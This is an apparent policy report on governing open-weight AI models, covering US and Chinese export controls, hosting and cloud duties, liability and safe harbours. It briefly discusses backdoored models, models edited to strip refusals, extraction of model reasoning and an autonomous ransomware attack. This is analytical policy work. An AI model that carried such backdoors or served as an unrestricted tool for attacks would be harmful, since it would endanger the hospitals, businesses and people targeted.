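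Another clause exempted closed models from control if they were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. This put a marginal risk test into export law, and it would have been hard to apply. Officials would have underrated efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 if they had measured power by training compute, and they would have had to choose the tests if they had used test results. The clause also meant that a foreign lab could loosen American controls by publishing the weights of a strong enough model. That is uncomfortable for a government, but keeping the controls in place would not have made the foreign model unavailable.

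The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. ECCN 4E091 was therefore never tested in practice. The administration objected that the rule burdened American firms and harmed relations with friendly countries by ranking them in tiers.

### The June directive

Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration's Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

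*US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the halt lasted two weeks, after which Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5. The department also reversed its decision on Fable 5.

The legal basis was questionable. Anthropic's weights had stayed on its own servers, and users abroad received only answers. BIS had previously advised that using software on someone else's server does not count as receiving an export of it. The government's better argument is probably that some answers, such as a working attack on a power station's software, could themselves be controlled technology. But that would justify controls only on dangerous answers, not on all use by foreigners.

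The directive was a very effective but very crude means of enforcement. Officials stopped two models without listing a new item or publishing a threshold, because one company controlled every copy. However, they could not block only the foreign users. Nationality is also a poor guide to risk, since the order covered a German nurse living in Ohio but not an American criminal.

The same directive could not have stopped people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded, so it gave customers a reason to prefer weights they could keep. An essay in Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to protect their independence, according to the essay. Because these are sales pitches, they are evidence of what suppliers thought customers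 feared, but they don't show how many customers switched.

### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the model had revived efforts to restrict Chinese open-weight models that officials had defeated the year before. Axios' anonymous sources described these earlier ideas:

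- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese labs on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office would issue a warning about Chinese labs, to discourage American companies from using their models.
- An executive order would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over technology supply chains against the models.

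Axios reports that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off Americans' access to Moonshot's models without a licence. But the list formally restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading its weights sends it almost nothing. A designation would probably reduce the use of published weights mainly by making companies cautious. A bank's lawyers, for example, would not want to justify depending on a blacklisted supplier. A designation would do more to stop American companies from selling chips to Moonshot or working with it on new models.

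Officials also had several complaints, including theft. The administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that covert distillation on an industrial scale could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House still supported open weights and ordinary distillation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

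Critics also complained that Chinese models might contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Others worried about misuse. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes officials' alarm to the combination of strong coding skills, open weights, low prices and weak guardrails.

Each complaint needs a different remedy. If Moonshot stole from Anthropic, it should be penalized whether or not it released its weights. If the problem is backdoors, it makes sense to restrict sensitive users such as banks and power companies, at least until someone has tested the model. If the problem is misuse by criminals, restricting lawful companies does very little. The case for urgency was weak in July, because a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. It is stronger now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has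 matched Claude Mythos 5 on some of AISI's simulated networks.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

On 24 July, technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 early signatories, and the total later passed 230. The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, increase competition among chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can recall published weights, but held that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny helps find flaws. They asked the government to expand access to computing, avoid "premature restrictions", and address unlawful copying through targeted laws.

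Many signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that use them. Commercial interest explains OpenAI's signature less well, since its main products are closed. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI among the opponents of open models.

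Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It could do so whether or not the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that only the Chinese army ever sees. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wrote that open weights may increase that risk, but that banning American businesses from using the models would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be American businesses.

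Amodei asked for three other measures. He said the United States should stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and should crack down on smuggling. He also wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the frontier but not past it. Finally, he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

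His critics saw a commercial motive. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Kai-Fu Lee, who has his own interest as founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said that who had not signed the letter was more revealing than who had, according to The Next Web. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that AI companies facing lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books are in a weak position to complain about others copying their outputs. It also objected that Anthropic's worry about China is that the wrong state will have powerful AI, which may be good American policy but is not a safety argument.

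The accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban does not fit its stated position. The point about commercial motives is harder to dismiss, since chip controls and action on distillation would both slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, but a company with a large safety staff can comply more easily than most. Still, Amodei's argument that a ban on business use would not stop attackers seems right, and it runs against his company's interest. It doesn't address the worry about backdoors, though, because the victims would be lawful American businesses.

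The main disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories assume it does. Amodei expects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using common materials, while a defence takes years to manufacture and distribute. Both could be right about different dangers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports the signatories on hacking, but a hospital can't protect patients from a new virus as quickly as a company can patch software. MacCarthy, who argued for reviewing open models in Tech Policy Press, agrees with the signatories that banning them would be a terrible idea, but thinks their campaign "overshot its mark".

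Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by the labs. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from altering the conversation history in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning.

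Trade diplomacy may have protected Chinese models as much as the letter or any other argument about openness did. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding back Entity List additions for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with China (Malay Mail, 2026).

### What a state can still control

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. A government has several places to act on a model like Kimi K3.

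| Where officials act | What they can still do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Make domestic companies remove the files or stop selling access | Foreign sites and direct file sharing |
| Corporate use | Forbid or discourage use by companies | Criminals, and products that hide which model they contain |
| Procurement | Refuse to buy products built on the model | Everyone who does not sell to the government |
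| Chips | Make it harder for the developer to train and serve its next model | The model already published |
| Private copies | Prosecute harmful use after discovering it | Nearly all private use |

Limits on companies work fairly well because companies have auditors, contracts and something to lose. Supply-chain powers are a useful precedent. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban also affected existing customers, but a downloaded model keeps working indefinitely without its developer.

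Officials would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Suppose a company fine-tunes Moonshot's Kimi K3 for a bank, mixes in weights from an American model and sells the result under a new name. If the ban covers every derivative, the bank may break the law without knowing it, but if it covers only Moonshot's original file, the company can avoid it by spending a few hours modifying the weights. Procurement rules can handle this problem better than a general ban, because a government can require its suppliers to disclose where their models came from.

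The United States has recently concentrated on chips. According to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, BIS was investigating in July whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would close a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

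Chip controls do not depend on recalling published files, but their effect on open weights is uncertain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek still released a strong model cheaply by managing memory better and using synthetic data. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, others can run the model on their own computers. Tighter chip controls could therefore make Chinese models weaker but give their developers more reason to release them.

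### China's choice

The Chinese government, unlike Washington, could stop Chinese weights from being published. Webster infers that officials did not see the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases, because open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring start-ups attention and investment, and undercut expensive American models.

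Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party. Webster doubts this, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China still has to get past identity checks and surveillance, whatever model they use. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. Xi Jinping's July speech supports either restriction or openness, since he called for open source in one passage and for security and control in the next.

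In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). The notice also required companies, effective immediately, to register before exporting any of these technologies and to report the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value. The proposal excludes technology that is already public, much as American law does.

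Companies would get a nearly automatic licence for a first open-source release of restricted AI technology, the ministry's spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The draft's strictest limits cover a narrower set of technologies. It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of AI tools that find software flaws. It would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data", a legal category for China's most sensitive data, according to a ChinaTechNews report, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

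Under the Chinese draft, foreigners can use a restricted model through an API without an export licence, but a company that installs the model on a customer's machines abroad needs one. The United States did the reverse in June, when a directive required a licence for hosted access while American law left published weights unrestricted. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a developer can withdraw hosted access after granting it.

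China's registration system has not ended open releases so far. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission for open release and overseas licensing, though neither company immediately confirmed it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after registration began. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is letting releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

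An automatic licence gives officials advance notice of each release, and they can stop granting it automatically. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Separately, DeepSeek has voluntarily set its own conditions for releasing its best models, which also limit their release.

### Countries without frontier labs

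Opponents argue that restrictions move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, and that they do the most harm to countries with little computing power. These two claims need to be tested separately.

Whether a restriction reduces risk or only shifts it to other models depends on what people can use instead. If the United States banned only American open weights, most users would lose little by switching, since the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months closer to the frontier than the best American one. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls can buy time and make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier, but are unlikely to decide who leads when developers everywhere share and adapt models. By contrast, restricting an ability that no open-weight model yet has does reduce access until another lab catches up.

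Another part of the argument is that restrictions push people towards less supervised models. That is a good objection to the June directive, which cut off foreign users from a service that Anthropic monitored. Anthropic could no longer monitor anyone who replaced the service with a downloaded model. It is a weaker objection to limits on open weights, because a user who switches from Amazon's Ergo to Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same private server is unsupervised with either model.

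Losing access to open models would harm countries with little computing power, but how much depends on which models they lose. A university in Kenya can't train a frontier model, but it may be able to fine-tune a small one for Swahili. It gains less from the largest models, because few institutions in poor countries can afford the hardware to run them. A ban limited to frontier models with dangerous abilities would leave the university most of its options, but a ban on all Chinese models, or a decision by Beijing to stop open releases, would take away many of the best ones. Export controls on open models could also make developers verify each user's identity, which another essay in Just Security warns would destroy the core of open access.

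These countries have faced export controls on computing before. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, India had to wait during the Cold War while the Pentagon objected to its request for an American supercomputer, and eventually received a licence for a mid-powered machine. Open weights weaken a supplier's power to deny access because a country can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it still depends on a foreign lab for the next version and on foreign chips to run any version.

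The November rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to prevent diversion to China, but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters. A Brazilian university could therefore download Kimi K3 freely but need an American licence for the chips to run it. An American cloud company in São Paulo might not need a licence. Limits on chips may now be a bigger obstacle for countries like these than limits on weights.

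Releases can also harm the same countries, since many of their hospitals and banks are poorly prepared for attacks that use a published hacking model. A government that restricts a dangerous release could reduce the harm by offering foreign hospitals and universities monitored access to the model. The June directive prevented such access.

Some critics of restrictions would build safeguards into the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. Poorer countries could then keep the weights, but they would have to trust the countries that make the chips. Older chips without the feature would also still run any model.

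## Duties on hosts, liability and safe harbours

A government can impose duties on the sites that host model weights and the cloud companies whose machines run them, even if it doesn't block the weights' release or control their export. Courts can also order compensation for harm the models cause.

### What hosting sites do now

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board, let it post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that after three days Hugging Face's chief executive offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the one-click demo, but the staff then decided to block it completely.

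Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts because a model both contains material from its training data and works as a tool. A moderator can judge whether a picture is illegal by looking at it, but a model may be able to produce illegal material even if it has never done so.

Hugging Face has since written a policy that bans, among other things, sexual content made or shared without the consent of the people shown. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private, gating it or disabling access. The company can also close the uploader's account, according to ConductAtlas' archived copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to a certified dispute body.

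Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into computers, but it is arguable whether this covers models that merely never refuse. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name said it was for "offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 without its refusals and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a rule depends on how uploaders describe their models, they mostly learn to choose less explicit names.

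A government could instead give hosts a list of specific models to remove. Sites can find exact copies automatically by comparing a short fingerprint of each file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses altered copies. Users can also move the files to another site. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, its users organised to copy them to Hugging Face, which ended up hosting more than 5,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

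On Hugging Face, a model's author can gate the model so that users must request access. By default, the site approves each request automatically once the user has shared some contact details, according to its *Hub documentation*. This gives the author a list of names and, Gorwa and Veale note, makes the licence easier to enforce because users have expressly accepted it. It does little to stop criminals, who can use a new email address. The site's "not for all audiences" tag is an even weaker age check, since visitors just click through a warning. Real identity checks would deter more people, including some with good reasons to stay anonymous.

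**Labels.** A host could require uploaders to name the original model and disclose whether they removed its refusals. This would help companies avoid using an uncensored version by accident, but it would also help attackers find one. Some uploaders would lie, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, suggests a partial check. It maps the links between models and datasets on Hugging Face, then uses them to predict which models are uncensored, starting from a few that are known to be. The map depends on information from uploaders, so the check would work less well when an uploader hides a model's origin.

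Requiring hosts to answer complaints by a deadline seems the easiest duty to justify, since victims often know about a harmful model before the host does. But hosts under pressure may remove too much. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing a clause against political activities in the underlying project's licence. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind the request. GitHub received similar demands from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the files worldwide.

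A duty to remove models needs published removal requests, stated reasons and a right of appeal. Hosts can't examine every model, as Hugging Face alone had more than 2.9 million in July 2026. Very few of those models account for most of the use, so a duty to test could start with the most popular models and the ones people report. Reports would have to trigger a test regardless of popularity, because a rarely downloaded model could still do serious damage.

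Gorwa and Veale point out that the EU's AI Act treats hosts as neither developers nor users of AI, although regulators can order removals under a separate product safety law. Treating hosts as distributors of a product would conflict with the rules that limit platforms' responsibility for what users upload.

### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face stores model files and also hosts "Spaces", demos that let people use a model in a browser without downloading it. In June 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, used a language model to check the code of popular Spaces. It found that only 3% filtered outputs and none filtered users' requests. The study also tested nine leading image-editing models, and seven undressed an AI-generated picture of a person in response to a simple request.

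The researchers then put up image-editing Spaces that returned an error message instead of a picture. Over a week they collected 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. These shares come from a few demos in one week and don't describe Hugging Face as a whole, but they are high enough to show that the missing filters matter.

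The findings prompted Senator Margaret Hassan, in a letter for Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), to ask which safeguards the host, the Space's author and the model's developer were each responsible for. The letter also cites a report that Hugging Face considers it technically impossible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true of a site where anyone can upload almost any program, but it is a poor excuse for not filtering the busiest image demos, because a free filter for explicit pictures already exists and some Spaces use it.

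Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the EU's new ban on AI systems for making sexual images without consent also covers systems without reasonable safeguards, which could affect many Spaces. But The Next Web points out that banning an app leaves the underlying model available. A host can realistically remove files, label them or restrict access to them. If a demo runs on the host's own machines, the host can also be asked to filter and keep records, as a cloud provider can.

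### Customer checks and monitoring in the cloud

Some cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access through an API, so they can filter and monitor requests much as the developer of a closed model does. Others rent out machines on which customers install whatever software they like. These companies know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and roughly how much data moves, but they normally don't inspect what customers do on the machines.

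Governments can require both kinds of company to identify customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with hacking. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reporting duty concerned training, so renting machines only to run a finished model would not have triggered it.

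Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open a new account, and they help the police investigate misuse. Criminals can get around the checks with stolen cards, shell companies or resellers. A company that sells access through a marketplace like OpenRouter may not know who the end users are, so the duty to check identities would have to fall on whoever deals with them directly.

Monitoring works only where the provider can see requests, and it produces many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, 100 of which are serious misuse, and its detector catches 90% of the misuse but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Staff would find 90 real cases among about 100,000 alerts, or roughly one in 1,100. They could rank the alerts or look for accounts with repeated alerts, but a law requiring the provider to report every alert would overwhelm the authorities with false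 reports.

Requiring every company that serves open-weight models to copy the automatic filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July could completely shut out defenders who lack their own hardware. To reduce this risk, a provider could let verified security firms use the model with fewer filters. Reading everything on rented machines would be much harder to justify, because it would expose hospital records and company secrets to catch a small number of abusers.

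Incident reporting is the most promising of these duties. A company that serves an open-weight model has logs that the model's developer lacks. It could report confirmed attacks to the authorities and tell the developer what the model was used for. This would fill much of the gap left by the reporting duties in European and American law, at least for attacks that go through an API.

### Who escapes both

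Hosting rules don't constrain people who already have a model's file, and cloud rules have no effect on those who can run the model on their own computers. A very large number of people can do that with small models. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Most image generators that people misuse are also small enough for home computers. But most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent the machines or pay a company to run it.

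State agencies and rich criminal groups can run models on their own machines or use a provider in a country without these rules. Duties on hosts and cloud providers therefore work best against opportunists who want a large model, and worst against skilled attackers and image abuse with small models. They still reduce casual image abuse, because many people who would use a free website would not set up a model at home.

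### How a liability claim works

Liability doesn't need to find the misuse in advance. It makes developers, hosts or modifiers expect to pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to prove several links:

- **Duty.** The defendant had to take reasonable care towards people like the victim. American courts usually accept this if the defendant created a risk of physical injury, but are more reluctant if the loss is purely financial.
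- **Breach.** The defendant failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken.
- **Foreseeability.** The harm was of a kind the defendant should have expected.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the failure, and the connection is close enough for the law to count it.

A later person's deliberate act can break the chain of causation, but it often does not if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that act. Someone who leaves explosives unlocked beside a school can't necessarily escape liability by blaming the child who takes them.

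Developers who release open weights can now very easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In the July industry letter on Microsoft's site, the signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". A company that signed it would struggle to argue in court that it had not foreseen modification. But the difficulty of tracing modified versions also helps the company, because a victim may never find out which model the attackers used.

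Reasonable care is the least settled element of liability. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* complains that legislators, agencies and courts have interpreted it in very different ways, and that existing customs come mainly from closed models. The point about customs is fair for filters and account bans, which an open-weight developer can't impose on downloaded copies. It is less persuasive for testing, since any developer can test its own model by fine-tuning it for harm before deciding whether to publish it.

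### One model, three parties

Suppose Osprey, the imaginary company with the large open-weight model, publishes the model with refusals. Petrel, a group of two hobbyists, edits the weights to remove the refusals and posts the result. A criminal gang downloads Petrel's version and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital loses $12 million, and a patient whose operation is delayed suffers lasting injury. Such an attack is plausible, since the security company Sysdig reported the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in July, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

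The gang is clearly liable, but it is abroad and nobody knows its members' names. The legal case against Petrel is stronger than the one against Osprey, because Petrel deliberately removed a safeguard and gave the result to strangers. But Petrel has almost no money, so the hospital's lawyers will focus mainly on Osprey.

Petrel's edit probably does not break the chain of causation by itself, since Osprey should have expected someone to make it. That could change if Petrel had spent months training the model on attack software and given it an ability that Osprey's tests could not have found. Courts would have to distinguish removing refusals from adding skills, which is sometimes difficult even with access to the files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a model that its makers fine-tuned on data stripped of safety material, but the original model had no moderation mechanism to remove.

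Osprey will also make a marginal risk argument, that the gang would have used Kimi K3.1 Pro if Osprey had published nothing. If the hospital can't show that Osprey's model made the attack possible or worse, the hospital's claim may fail on causation. But a court might not accept Osprey's argument, because it would let every developer of an equally capable model avoid liability by pointing to the others.

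Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. American law mostly reserves it for defective products and unusually dangerous activities, and it is unclear whether model weights qualify as either.

| Party | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Pays if it skipped a reasonable precaution and that caused the harm | Pays if its model caused the harm, however careful it was |
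| Petrel | Probably pays, if anyone can identify it | Pays, but can't cover the loss |
| The gang | Liable, but out of reach | Liable, but out of reach |
| The hospital | Bears the loss if Osprey was careful | Bears less, unless it neglected its own security |

The EU is about to move partway towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably covers Osprey but not Petrel. The patient could try a claim, but the hospital could not recover its business losses under the directive. Any claim would also face the unresolved question of whether a model is "defective" because a criminal can misuse it.

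### What each rule does to the decision to publish

Suppose that if a developer called Osprey takes no special precautions, there is a 30% chance that criminals use its model to do $60 million of damage, an expected loss of $18 million. For $4 million, Osprey could remove hacking material from the training data, cutting the chance to 20% and the expected loss to $12 million. A court could find Osprey negligent for skipping this precaution, because it costs less than the $6 million by which it reduces the expected loss.

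If an equally good hacking model is already available, the same precaution might only cut the total risk from 30% to 28%. That would save $1.2 million, and a court could reasonably excuse Osprey.

In the first version, publication might earn Osprey $10 million through paid support and reputation. Under negligence, Osprey would then spend $4 million on the precaution, owe nothing for the remaining harm, and gain $6 million by publishing. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $12 million for that harm, so it would lose $6 million by publishing and would keep the weights private.

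Whether that is a good result depends on how much everyone else gains from the release. If universities, small firms and defenders would gain $20 million, society would gain $14 million overall, so strict liability would prevent a useful release. If they would gain only $1 million, society would lose $5 million, and a negligence rule would allow a bad release. Open weights are a particularly hard case for strict liability because the developer pays for the harm but collects little of the benefit, whereas a closed developer can add the expected cost to its subscription prices.

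Negligence seems the better general rule for this reason, perhaps with strict liability for a narrow class of models above a measured danger threshold. Neither rule works well for a catastrophe. Wren, with $40 million in annual revenue, could never pay a $1 billion judgment, so the threat of one would make it little more cautious than the fear of bankruptcy already does. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk, but they have almost no record of past losses.

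### The Manhattan Institute's trade

A safe harbour protects those who meet stated conditions. The best-known recent safe-harbour proposal for open weights is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026. It would protect AI labs from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, and does not concern lawsuits like the hospital's.

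The protection gives labs legal room to cooperate on security, including against the theft and distillation of their models. In return, labs that claim it must commit to publishing capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. A small lab that already publishes its weights and has no agreements with rivals would gain very little directly.

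Because the hospital could still sue Osprey for negligence, this safe harbour mostly avoids the usual objection that protected companies stop taking care. But the arrangement could weaken care in less direct ways. Labs that are allowed to discuss safety with each other could settle on a low common standard, and a promised release date puts pressure on everyone to let the model pass. The evaluator would need to be free to miss the date, and should not depend on the labs for its next contract.

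How much labs would give up for the antitrust shield is also uncertain. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Felstead (2025) identifies three legal risks when labs cooperate this way, which are limiting output, dividing up markets and sharing information. But in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. If Miller is right, the shield may not be enough to persuade a lab to release a valuable model. If Congress grants the shield without conditions, it can no longer offer it in exchange for a release, as the Manhattan Institute proposes.

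The objection about care is much stronger against a different proposal, a safe harbour from liability for harm. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, discussed basing such a safe harbour for open models on certification and testing. Suppose the law gave Osprey full immunity for taking the $4 million precaution. A further $2 million step might cut the risk from 20% to 12% and reduce expected harm by $4.8 million, but Osprey would no longer have a financial reason to take it. Under ordinary negligence law, skipping that step could count as careless.

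A presumption of reasonable care would be safer than immunity. If Osprey had passed the tests, the court would presume it had taken reasonable care, but the hospital could rebut this by showing that Osprey ignored a known danger or failed to take a cheap further precaution. Small developers would have a clearer standard to meet than they do now, though less certainty than immunity would give them.

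### Protecting the people who test models

Outside safety researchers need a different kind of protection, because trying to get past a company's safeguards may break its terms of use and put them at risk of a lawsuit or a closed account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main hacking law, but that policy doesn't bind companies. A safe harbour would bar companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts if the researchers tested responsibly, avoided harming users and reported what they found.

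A safe harbour for researchers would not obviously make developers less careful. It helps other people discover problems, whereas a safe harbour for developers protects the company that may have caused them. Attackers could claim to be doing research, so the conditions need to rule out data theft and damage to live systems.

Open weights already solve part of the problem, since a researcher can test a downloaded copy without an account. But other laws still apply, and testing whether a model makes child abuse images could be a crime. This is one reason to allow approved bodies to do it under supervision. Even a good legal defence may be hard to use. After wrongly taking down a popular video downloader, GitHub set up a $1 million fund in 2020 for developers facing copyright claims over their tools. Gorwa and Veale note that developers must identify themselves to contest such a claim, which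 some won't do.

### Compared with limits on publication

| Tool | Whom it affects | Main cost | Effect on lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosting sites | People who need an easy download or demo | Moderation and wrongful removals | Small if removals are narrow |
| Duties on cloud providers | People without enough hardware | Identity checks, false alarms and lost privacy | Moderate for large models, almost none for small ones |
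| Liability | Developers, modifiers and hosts with money to lose | Legal uncertainty and insurance | Small under negligence, possibly large under strict liability |
| Limits on publication | Everyone who would have downloaded the model | Testing, delay and lost uses | Large for the models covered |

Limiting publication is the only tool that can keep a new ability from skilled attackers with their own machines, and it works only until they steal the model or someone else publishes an equivalent. The other tools leave the weights available to universities that want to study them and companies that want to run them privately. That makes these tools a better first choice for frequent harms that each do limited damage, such as fraud and sexual images, since hosts and courts can learn from early cases.

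Biological weapons are the hard case for relying on liability. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that such attacks are limited less by access to information than by laboratory skill, equipment, materials and DNA screening, and that foreign models will remain available anyway. That is a good reason to strengthen DNA screening and controls on equipment and materials first. But if tests showed that a model could get a novice past most of the remaining obstacles, a lawsuit after an attack would be almost useless, and delaying publication could be justified even if it gained only a few months.

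## Public support for open models

Governments can support open models with computing time, grants, data, guaranteed purchases or free testing, and can ask for safety work in return. Liability and limits on publication, by contrast, matter only once someone has paid to train a model. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights, but called on the government to create good conditions for open models.

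### Public computing time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free access to government supercomputers and commercial clouds. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The Action Plan recommended a permanent centre to run it, and NSF invited organisations to apply. In September 2026, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center and awarded it $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The award, about $7 million a year, pays for a national portal, training and user support, while government agencies and more than 25 private partners supply the computing.

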